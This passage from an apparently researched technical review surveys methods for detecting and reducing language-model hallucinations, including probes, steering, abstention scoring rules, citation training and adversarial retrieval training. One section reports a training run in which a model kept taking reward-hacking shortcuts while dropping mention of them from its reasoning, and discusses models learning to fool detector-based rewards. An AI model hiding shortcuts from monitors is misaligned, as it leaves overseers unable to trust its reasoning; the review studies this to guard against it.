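Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B trivia answers, probes trained on long answers had an AUROC within five percentage points of that of probes trained on trivia. On long answers, the trivia-trained probes scored about ten points lower than those trained on long answers, regardless of how many training examples they had. This is a practical drawback because trivia answers are much easier to label.

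The method can miss factual errors that consist of a false connection between real entities, such as "Marie Curie was born in Paris." The labeling system sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues list these errors as the main limit of their approach.

The probes also worked on text from other models. In comparisons of five models, a LoRA probe typically lost only two to four percentage points when its model read another model's answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also detects unsupported text from the hidden states of a separate "observer" model. A user could therefore check a closed model's text with only black-box access to that model, as Wilson and Akrout's detector does. These results suggest that much of the signal comes from how the reading model processes the text, rather than from anything specific to the model that wrote it.

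### Nonlinear probes

A linear probe can't detect a pattern in which two activation values signal an error only in combination. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) therefore used a small neural network with several layers. They report that AUROC rose from 90.2% to 95.3% on long factual answers and from 83.4% to 92.2% on trivia, but that AUROC on medical answers fell from 96.5% to 95.5%.

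These figures are doubtful because the paper reports identical accuracy and AUROC for every probe on every dataset. The two measures rarely match, so at least one column is probably wrong. If the numbers are accuracy, they mean little, since hallucinated tokens are rare.

The paper also reports the share of hallucinated tokens caught with a 10% false alarm rate. Replacing the linear probe with the more complicated one raised this share only from 68.9% to 70.2% on long factual answers. On trivia it rose from 17.3% to 68.9%, but the second figure matches the linear probe's result on long answers to four digits, so it may be a copying error. Lee and colleagues found that linear and nonlinear probes differed by at most 0.2 percentage points in AUROC, and they attribute the disagreement to the different kinds of text tested. For now, there is little reason to prefer the more complicated probe.

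### Probes on unfamiliar subjects

Probes often fail on material unlike their training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both linear probes and more elaborate detectors performed close to chance on new datasets. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers based on individual neurons in five models and six fields of knowledge. The average AUROC was 78.3% within a field and 56.3% across fields.

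One explanation is that different kinds of hallucination produce different patterns of internal activity. Lee and colleagues found that the directions separating right from wrong answers in their three datasets were almost perpendicular, so a probe for one would be nearly useless for another. Their remedy is to refit the probe with a modest number of labeled examples from the new field.

Obeso and colleagues report more encouraging results. Their linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 87% on medical answers and 86% on mathematics problems, although its training set contained neither dataset. They trained it on about 25,000 answers covering many subjects, and this breadth probably accounts for much of the difference. But good performance on new questions may also reflect labeling conventions shared by the training and test data, a problem that *Grounding Probes* acknowledges in its own tests.

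### Familiar names and false answers

Researchers have also tried to find out what the hidden states represent, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each hidden state from a few directions in a large dictionary. They call the directions features and interpret each one by looking at the text that activates it.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found some features in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to familiar names and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another for the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The same two features also distinguished known from unknown basketball players, movies and cities.

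When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the 2-billion-parameter model declined almost every question about unfamiliar names, and even one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature instead, it invented facts about a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss.

Anthropic's researchers described a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in a 2025 study on the website Transformer Circuits Thread, by tracing how features raise or lower one another's activity. "Can't answer" features were active by default when a user asked a question, and "known answer" features suppressed them when the subject was familiar. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". When asked about the unknown name Michael Batkin, it declined. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a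 seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

This mechanism can also cause hallucinations. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

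Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested how well probes detect wrong answers that depend on something the model learned about the subject. They identified these answers by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and checking whether its predictions changed a lot. One example is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", since training texts often mention Obama and Chicago together. On Llama-3-8B, the best probe had an AUROC of 93% for errors that didn't depend on what the model had learned about the subject, but only 69% for errors that did.

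Hidden states therefore seem to be a better indicator of whether a model is recalling something than of whether what it recalls is true. A probe's usefulness also depends on how well known the subject is. For the least-known subjects, 94% of answers were errors of the easily detected kind and 1% were errors of the harder kind. For the best-known subjects, the shares were 34% and 14%.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

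A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information about errors, but the model may not use that information, which might be a side effect of something else. Changing a feature and checking whether the answer changes is a better test, but a large enough change could alter the answer by disrupting the model in ways that never happen in normal use. The Anthropic researchers had to use changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features also did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

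Che and Li (2026) tested this objection on the Gemma features in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*. They first repeated the original intervention, which raised the model's refusal rate on questions about unfamiliar names from 33% to 79%. Then they set the "unknown" feature at the name itself to a high value that still occurs in ordinary text. The refusal rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting the feature far above its normal range at the same place raised the rate by 12 points.

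They also copied the feature's value from questions about unfamiliar names into matched questions about familiar ones. This reproduced 12% of the normal difference in how often the model declined, again too little to distinguish from zero with 148 pairs. The same kind of test found a strong effect for a direction linked to refusing instructions, so the method can detect an effect.

Broader directions, fitted to the average difference between familiar and unfamiliar names, gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the value for unfamiliar names reproduced 89% of the normal difference, but removing it eliminated only 7%. Llama may hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy would have little effect. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27% and removal eliminated 61%. The LessWrong post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B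 represents whether a question is answerable separately from whether it will decline to answer.

A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. This is a more serious problem for explaining or correcting a model than for detecting its errors, because a probe that reliably predicts errors is useful either way. But a signal that only correlates with errors in the probe's training data may disappear on new subjects, so a developer would still have to test the probe on the kinds of questions it will be used for.

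### Changing an answer during writing

A probe's output can serve as a reward in later training or trigger a correction while the model is writing. The simplest correction is to stop answering. Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B abstain whenever any token's risk passed a cutoff. Without the cutoff, it attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter cutoffs made the remaining answers more accurate, but cutoffs strict enough to meaningfully reduce hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

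Steering instead adds a chosen direction, *d*, to the hidden state at each step:

*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

The number *α* sets the strength. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) describes inference-time intervention, a 2023 method that takes its directions from probes. Lee and colleagues found that removing the direction associated with hallucination made Qwen2.5-7B more truthful on a multiple-choice test, and strengthening it made the model less truthful.

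Steering can easily replace one kind of error with another. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) steered Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction. Pushing toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%. Pushing toward "familiar" cut refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero, but it couldn't supply the missing facts. Without steering, none of the answers the model gave about the most obscure Polish subjects were correct. Che and Li cite a replication on a Qwen model in which steering one feature didn't improve calibration and removing several features increased hallucination.

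DoLa, introduced in 2023 by Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues, changes how the software picks the next token. It compares the predictions of an early layer with those of the last one and favors tokens whose probability has risen by the largest factor. If "1968" rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and "1969" from 0.05 to 0.40, ordinary decoding would favor 1968, but DoLa would favor 1969 because its probability rose eightfold. This helps when the later layers contribute the correct fact, but it makes an error more likely when they contribute a false one. The comparison could also penalize common words that early layers already predict correctly, so DoLa considers only tokens that are reasonably likely according to the last layer.

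### Checking faithfulness with LatentAudit

When the model has retrieved documents to work from, software can compare its hidden states with those documents instead of looking for a general sign of error. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, present a detector of this kind. It picks the eight most distinctive tokens in an answer and averages their hidden states. A separate embedding model turns the retrieved text into a vector, and a fitted table of weights converts that vector to the same length. LatentAudit then computes the distance between the answer vector, *a*, and the evidence vector, *e*:

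*D* = √((*a* − *e*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*a* − *e*))

*Σ* is the covariance, a table of how much the vectors' entries normally vary, separately and together. Using its inverse gives more weight to unusual differences. Suppose two directions are uncorrelated, with a variance of 1 in the first and 0.04 in the second. A difference of (1, 0.1) then gives a distance of 1.12, while a difference of (0.5, 0.5) gives 2.55, even though its Euclidean length is smaller. LatentAudit flags an answer whose distance exceeds a cutoff.

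The setup needs only about 200 labeled examples. On medical questions with Llama-3-8B, the AUROC was 94.2%, close to that of GPT-4o as a judge, and each check took less than a millisecond. Yu and colleagues made the unsupported examples by substituting contradictory passages, and the resulting errors are probably easier to detect than natural ones. In a harder test, the substitute passages were on the right topic but lacked some of the evidence, and AUROC was only 82% to 86% on questions that required combining two documents. This test resembles a very common citation problem, in which the cited page is real but doesn't quite support the claim.

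The detector transferred fairly well between subjects. It scored 91.6% on the two-document questions with settings from the medical questions, compared with 92.8% with settings from the two-document questions themselves. Its score on the medical questions fell by four percentage points when it used the two-document settings. But like an entailment test, it would probably pass an answer that repeats a false statement from a retrieved page.

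A customer can't repeat this check if the company keeps the model's weights and hidden states secret. Yu and colleagues therefore add a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The proof covers subtracting the two vectors and comparing their distance with a published cutoff. It takes about 12 milliseconds to produce, and anyone can verify it.

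This "verifiable deployment" proves only that the company had two vectors and a covariance table that pass the distance test. The proof leaves out the calculations that turn the prompt and documents into those vectors, because proving a whole model's computation would take too long. The two proved steps therefore don't show that the answer vector came from the advertised model, or that the evidence vector came from the documents the customer saw. Yu and colleagues also say that the proof doesn't establish whether the distance is a good measure of faithfulness.

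The cost of verification is also unclear. The paper puts the total for checking a proof on Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, at $0.0017 per query in one place and $1.09 per verification in another.

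## Fine-tuning models to abstain, state facts and cite

A probe can flag a false answer without changing the model, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that it makes fewer false statements, abstains more often or cites sources better. Most of these methods change what training rewards, so this section first explains why ordinary training leads models to guess.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

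In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Falsehoods in that text cause some hallucinations, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model would hallucinate even if all the text were true. The proof connects writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones.

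Suppose a set of statements is half true ones and half randomly chosen false ones. Any language model can sort them. Software reads the probability the model gives to each statement and labels it true if the probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. The model's error rate when it writes is then at least:

2 × (error rate when sorting) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

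Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, including "I don't know". The last term, *δ*, compares the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff with their true share of the text it is learning to imitate. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because correcting a mismatch would lower the loss.

For a person whose birthday the model has never seen, one of the 365 possible statements about the date is true and 364 are false. The model has no basis for preferring any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the software labels every statement false. That is right for the false half of the set and wrong for the true half, so the sorting error rate is 50%. *δ* is zero because no statement is above the cutoff. The formula gives a minimum writing error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, the same as the error rate of a random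 guess among 365 dates.

A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never write a falsehood, but its *δ* would be large because ordinary text is very different. The proof therefore doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. Later training can reduce it, but the model's probabilities then match the text it learned from less closely.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from its regularities, but it can't infer a person's birthday from their name. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

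The proof uses an estimate from Alan Turing's work, in which the share of a sample that appears only once indicates how much the sample has missed. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people mentioned only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next mention will concern someone new. Even a model that memorizes every birthday it reads once can only guess the birthdays of people missing from the sample.

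Models rarely get national capitals wrong, which fits the theory because every capital appears many times in the training data. The theory explains invented references less well, since most books and articles also appear many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

The theory covers only pretrained models, but models often still guess after later training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the September 2025 preprint of the same work, describes asking an open model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

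### A scoring rule that rewards abstention

Kalai and colleagues blame part of this on benchmarks. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model can only gain by guessing. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little. Developers use these scores to choose training data and methods, so a method that replaces guesses with "I don't know" can appear to make a model worse.

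The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a chosen level of confidence. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *t*.

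With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. One that is 70% sure should abstain, because its expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Without a penalty, *t* is zero, and any guess that has a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

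The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong load limit for an elevator could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question (an "open rubric") and testing models with several penalties. Users seldom state how sure they want a model to be, so models would still need a sensible default.

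### Fewer errors or fewer answers

A model can make fewer errors by learning more or by answering fewer questions, so a lower error rate means little without the accuracy and abstention rates. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, describes the questions as collected adversarially against GPT-4's responses, so models make errors on them much more often than in everyday use.

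| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but their scores were nearly the same when both had to guess. GPT-5-mini therefore made far fewer errors mainly because it abstained, not because it could answer more questions correctly. It mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered about 62% more of the questions, but only about one in ten of those extra answers was right. The comparison doesn't show which part of GPT-5-mini's training taught it to abstain.

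The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors without training. The model answers twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the user gets "I don't know". The error rates in the table are the differences between the published scores with and without a penalty of 1. Rounding can put the figures off by about a percentage point.

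| Model | Right / wrong / no answer | With the agreement check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it also removed some correct answers from every model, so ordinary accuracy fell for all four. With a penalty of 1 point per error, all four scores rose.

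Stating the scoring rule in the prompt made models abstain more as the penalty grew, with one exception, but they still didn't abstain enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no agreement check, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A prompt can change how willing a model is to guess, but it doesn't fix overconfidence, which is the main reason to train models to abstain.

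### Refusals, ranked answers and rewards

The simplest kind of training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. To teach abstention, a developer asks the model each question several times and checks the answers against a key. The developer then uses the verified answer as the example answer if the model was usually right, and "I don't know" if it was usually wrong.

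The examples have to come from the model being trained, because one model may be able to answer a question that another can't. Training on the correct answer to every question can teach the model to state things it has no basis for, because some of the answers will be facts it doesn't know. Too many refusals in the examples can make the model refuse questions it could answer. This is especially likely if the refused questions share a surface feature, such as an unusual name, because the model may learn to refuse every question with that feature.

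Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same question instead of single examples. For factuality, a claim checker can score both answers, and the one with better support becomes the preferred answer, *a*, over the other, *b*. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes this loss:

−ln *σ*(*β*[ln(*π*(*a*)/*π*₀(*a*)) − ln(*π*(*b*)/*π*₀(*b*))])

Here *π* is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, *π*₀ is the probability it assigned before tuning, *σ* is the sigmoid function, and *β* sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. The loss falls when *a* becomes more likely relative to *b* than it was before tuning.

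The result depends on how the developer ranks the answers. Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and another makes 20 claims, 16 of them supported. Ranking by the share of supported claims favors the first answer, 90% to 80%, and trains the model to write less, while ranking by their number favors the second, which has four unsupported claims instead of one. As with short answers, a lower error rate could just mean that the model's answers contain less information.

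In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training rewards the better ones. The scoring rule can serve directly as the reward. In a widely used version called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the average for that question more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose eight attempts produce three right answers, two wrong ones and three abstentions. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average is 0.375. Abstentions and wrong answers are equally far below it, so training discourages both equally. If a wrong answer scores −3 instead, the average becomes −0.375. A right answer is then 1.375 above average, an abstention is 0.375 above, and a wrong answer is 2.625 below. These differences add up to −1.125 for the five attempts that gave an answer, so training shifts the model toward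 abstaining on this question. This is consistent with the rule, because only 60% of the model's answers were right, which is below the 75% threshold.

Grading mistakes also change when the model learns to abstain. If the grader wrongly rejects 10% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one, an answer with probability *p* of being right gets credit with probability 0.9*p*. With the 3-point penalty, answering then scores better on average than abstaining only when *p* is above 0.75/0.9, or about 83%, so the model would learn to abstain on some questions it should have answered.

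### Training a model to cite

The same three methods can teach a model to cite, with supported citations as the goal instead of right answers. For example, a method called Front uses preference tuning. The preferred answers are cited responses from a GPT model, and the rejected ones are responses from a weaker model, according to *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026).

Yu and colleagues argue that, with examples alone, a model treats a marker such as "[2]" as a generic symbol with little connection to the second document, so it can attach the wrong number or one that matches no document. C2-Cite turns each marker into a single token and replaces that token's usual vector with the average of the vectors for all the tokens in the document it cites. The marker for a page about the Moon, for example, starts with a vector that reflects the page's content.

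Before the model writes each token, a small classifier decides whether it should be ordinary text or a citation. For a citation, the model converts its current hidden state into another vector and compares it with each document's vector. It then turns the resulting scores into probabilities, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three documents become 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adds a loss for choosing the wrong document, another for putting citations in the wrong places, and a third that increases the attention from later tokens to earlier citations.

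Because this method chooses only among the supplied documents, it shouldn't produce a number that matches none of them. It may still cite the wrong one of two similar documents, because averaging hundreds of token vectors could hide a small difference, such as a single date. Yu and colleagues report that, on three question-answering datasets, the method improved on Front by an average of 5.8% in a combined measure of citation recall and precision, and by 17.4% in answer correctness. An entailment model judged citation recall, so the citation scores partly reflect that model's mistakes.

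### Rubrics built from evidence

A research agent that writes long reports is harder to train because no single answer is right. Developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that an LLM judge scores one by one. Most methods start with a question and have a model write the criteria, but the model may not know what a good answer should contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence first and then writes the question and the rubric together.

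Their software picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and has a model divide it into narrower questions, up to three levels deep. It keeps only questions for which it can find supporting documents. A model then combines the narrowest ones into one research question and a rubric with about seven criteria. A second model, GPT-5.1, checks each result, and it revised more than 90% of those the researchers kept. The judge scores a report on every criterion, and a weighted average gives the rubric score. The total reward is:

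*R* = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

A report that scores 0.8 on the rubric, 0.5 on citations and 1 on the other two parts gets 0.8 in total. Raising either the rubric score or the citation score to 1 would add 0.1 to the total, so the model could partly make up for poor citations with better coverage.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 9,064 such questions. The table gives citation scores on a benchmark of scientific questions.

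| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, before training | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| After supervised tuning on 200 examples | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 91.5% | 72.2% |
| DR Tulu-8B, a rival trained for about 13 times as long | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4% | 43.1% |

Training on the 200 supervised examples produced most of the gain in citation quality and took about 3 hours of processor time, compared with 750 for the reinforcement learning. A developer who only wants better citations might reasonably start there. The different kinds of rubric tested all used the same citation reward, so comparing them doesn't show how much that reward contributed.

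Zhu and colleagues tested the rubrics by changing three to five facts in each of 750 reports. The judge failed to score the original above the altered version in 46 cases with the evidence-based rubrics, and in 99 cases with rubrics written from the question and search results. But a criterion can only catch errors in the facts it covers, so a model could still invent other details in its report. Zhu and colleagues also warn that their sources may not suit specialized fields such as medicine and law.

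### Probe scores as rewards

Checking every claim in a long answer with a search engine and an LLM judge makes training expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes instead in *Features as Rewards*. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, using about 20,000 questions that ask for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search supplied the labels for the probes.

One probe finds the factual claims in a text, and a second estimates the chance that each claim is hallucinated. When that chance is high, the model gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two further probes grade its response, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by scores for readability and staying on topic, so a fluent but irrelevant correction gets a low reward. Grading with probes cost about one-ninetieth as much as using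 Gemini with search.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. It wrote 32 versions of each retraction or correction and kept the one that the probes scored highest. If the original model had written 100 hallucinated claims, the reduction would break down like this:

| Cause of the reduction | Hallucinated claims removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer errors to begin with | 10 |
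| Seeing corrections in its text led the model to make fewer errors later in the answer | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections fixed errors, after subtracting any they introduced | 13 |

The trained model alone therefore hallucinated only about 10% less, and most of the benefit requires running the probes while the model writes. With the same probes and with corrections inserted into its text, the original model hallucinated about 31% less without any extra training, which is more than half of the headline reduction. Some of the improvement also comes from the model making fewer claims, since a retraction counts as a success. The researchers report that performance on standard benchmarks didn't suffer.

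Training could have made the probes useless by teaching the model to write errors that the probes score as safe. During training, the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so the model in training could not raise its reward by changing its own hidden states. Afterward, the researchers ran the probes on the trained model to choose among the 32 versions, which improved the results slightly. This improvement is indirect evidence that suggests the probes could still distinguish better corrections from worse ones. A stronger check would compare the probes' AUROC before and after training, using fresh labels from a source not used in training.

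### The risk of training against a detector

When a detector's score is used as a reward, a model can earn it by fixing the problem or by hiding the signs of it. Google reported a case of hiding in October 2026. In a small training run that was not for any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

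*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, but its use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, so anyone who monitored only its reasoning would have thought it was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start.

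In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Some training on reasoning may still be safe. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's safety team, mentions a framework for judging when developers can train on reasoning without making it much harder to read.

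The case applies only partly to hallucination probes. A model can easily leave a word out of its reasoning and still take the same shortcut, but it is harder for it to hide an error from a probe that reads a frozen copy of the model, because only the text it writes can affect the score. Prasad and colleagues also argue that a simple probe has fewer loopholes than a large reward model. A probe that reads the model being trained is easier to evade, because each update can change the hidden states the probe depends on.

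Even a frozen probe misses some errors, and training could push a model toward them. Probes are much worse at detecting false answers that the model associates strongly with a subject, such as the wrong birthplace for a famous person. If those errors score well while others are penalized, training may remove mainly the errors the probe detects easily. The number of warnings from the probe would then fall faster than the number of errors.

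A developer can guard against this by keeping a second detector out of training and regularly checking a sample of answers against outside sources. If the training probe's score improves while the outside error rate stays the same, the model is probably learning to score well on the probe rather than to answer accurately. A comparison run without the probe reward, like Google's run without the penalty, would help show whether the reward is the cause.

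### Fine-tuning through a commercial interface

A customer who is allowed to fine-tune a closed model can use supervised fine-tuning on examples of verified answers, refusals and properly cited responses from their own field. They can use preference pairs and custom rewards only if the provider accepts them for that model. They cannot use C2-Cite or probe rewards, which require changing the model's internal vectors or accessing its hidden states.

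The customer can't inspect what training changed, so they can only check its effect by comparing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers before and after training, on questions left out of the training set. These test questions should include some from outside the customer's field, to check whether the model now refuses questions it used to answer correctly.

OpenAI is withdrawing this option. Customers without it can still state a scoring rule in the prompt or use the two-answer agreement check, both of which need only black-box access. They can also train an open-weight model. Zhu and colleagues put the total cost of training their research agent at about $1,700.

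## Adversarial training of models and verifiers

In adversarial training, an opponent searches for inputs that make a model fail, and the developer trains the model on those inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, prepares a model for the kinds of examples its developer thought to collect. The opponent can be another language model or a program that tries a list of changes to an input. Developers train both models that write answers and verifiers that check them this way.

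### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights *θ* that give a low average loss, *L*, over examples with an input *x* and a correct output *y*. Adversarial training instead looks for:

min over *θ* of average over (*x*, *y*) of [max over *a* in *A* of *L*(*θ*, *a*(*x*), *y*)]

Here *A* is the set of changes the opponent can make to the input. Suppose three versions of a question have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.6. Ordinary training on all three lowers their average, 0.7, while adversarial training lowers the largest loss, 1.6, until another version has the largest loss.

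Adversarial training first became popular in image recognition, where an attacker can use the gradient to change every pixel very slightly. This doesn't work directly on text, because no token lies halfway between "1969" and "1968", and changing one word can change the right answer. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work that made small changes to the words' vectors instead. The altered vectors usually match no real text, however, so most methods for language models choose the worst input from a short list or train a second model to write bad inputs. Both approaches find only the worst input they try, so a worse one may exist.

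### Teaching a model to ignore misleading passages

Fang and colleagues used a method called RAAT to train Llama 2 7B to answer correctly even when a search returns irrelevant or false passages. They made four versions of each training question, all with a passage that contained the right answer. One version had only that passage. The others also had an irrelevant passage, a passage on the right topic without the answer, or a passage in which the researchers had replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

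At each step, the software computes the loss on all four versions and combines the highest and lowest:

loss = *L*max + 0.1 × (*L*max − *L*min)²

If the four losses are 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2, the result is 1.2 + 0.1 × (1.2 − 0.4)² = 1.264. The second term discourages the model from doing much better on one version than on another. The model also learns to classify the kind of passage it receives.

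The table shows how often the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer on 3,000 test questions.

| Training | Correct passage only | Correct and false passages | Average of all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 38.4% | 43.2% |
| Correct passages only | 74.0% | 65.4% | 69.6% |
| All four versions, weighted equally | 80.2% | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| RAAT | 83.1% | 82.1% | 82.2% |

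When the model was trained only on correct passages, adding a false passage lowered its accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. The drop was 0.9 points after training on all four versions equally and 1.0 points with RAAT. RAAT's focus on the worst version therefore raised accuracy slightly in general, but it didn't make the model more resistant to false passages than including them in the training data did.

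It is also unclear what the model learned. When two passages contradict each other, the model has to rely on what it already knows or on signs of editing, such as a name that doesn't fit the rest of the passage. Looking for signs of editing wouldn't help against a carefully written falsehood.

*ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model to write the false passages. This attacker, based on Mistral 7B, reads a question and a real passage and writes similar passages with false information. The answering model, based on Llama 2 7B, then reads each false passage, and the method measures the perplexity of the correct answer. The passages that produce the highest and lowest perplexity form a preference pair, which is used to train the attacker to write more misleading text. Next, the answering model trains on shuffled lists of real and false passages. Its loss rewards the correct answer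 and penalizes any change in its predictions caused by the attack. The two models alternate training for several rounds.

In the main test, each question came with five retrieved passages and five false ones. Exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, rose from 46.3% before the adversarial rounds to 54.2% after two rounds. It rose by about two points on two other datasets. After a third round, eight of the nine reported scores fell slightly. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) adopted the same alternating training in its design for an AI search system.

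Newer models may not need adversarial training to cope with ordinary search results. *Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of training on four datasets, using the top five passages from a search. Llama 3 8B averaged 49.2% after fine-tuning with the top search result for each question, 48.3% with a randomly chosen result and 44.3% with RAAT. Another robust-training method, IRM, which penalizes differences in performance between sets of documents, was the best method for the older Llama 2 7B but scored lower than both simple methods on Llama 3 8B.

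Ding and colleagues didn't plant false passages in their tests, so their results provide little evidence about deliberate deception. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) found that polished false evidence raised models' belief in real-world misinformation, and that a single piece could have a meaningful effect.

### Training a verifier on near misses

A verifier learns little from claims that are obviously wrong. Suppose it estimates the probability, *p*, that a passage supports a claim. For an unsupported claim, the usual loss is −ln(1 − *p*), and its gradient with respect to the verifier's raw score is *p*. If the passage is about the Moon landing and the claim is about the price of butter, *p* might be 0.02, so the example barely changes the weights. If the claim describes the landing but gives the wrong year, *p* might be 0.7, and the gradient is 35 times as large. Researchers call near misses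 like this hard negatives.

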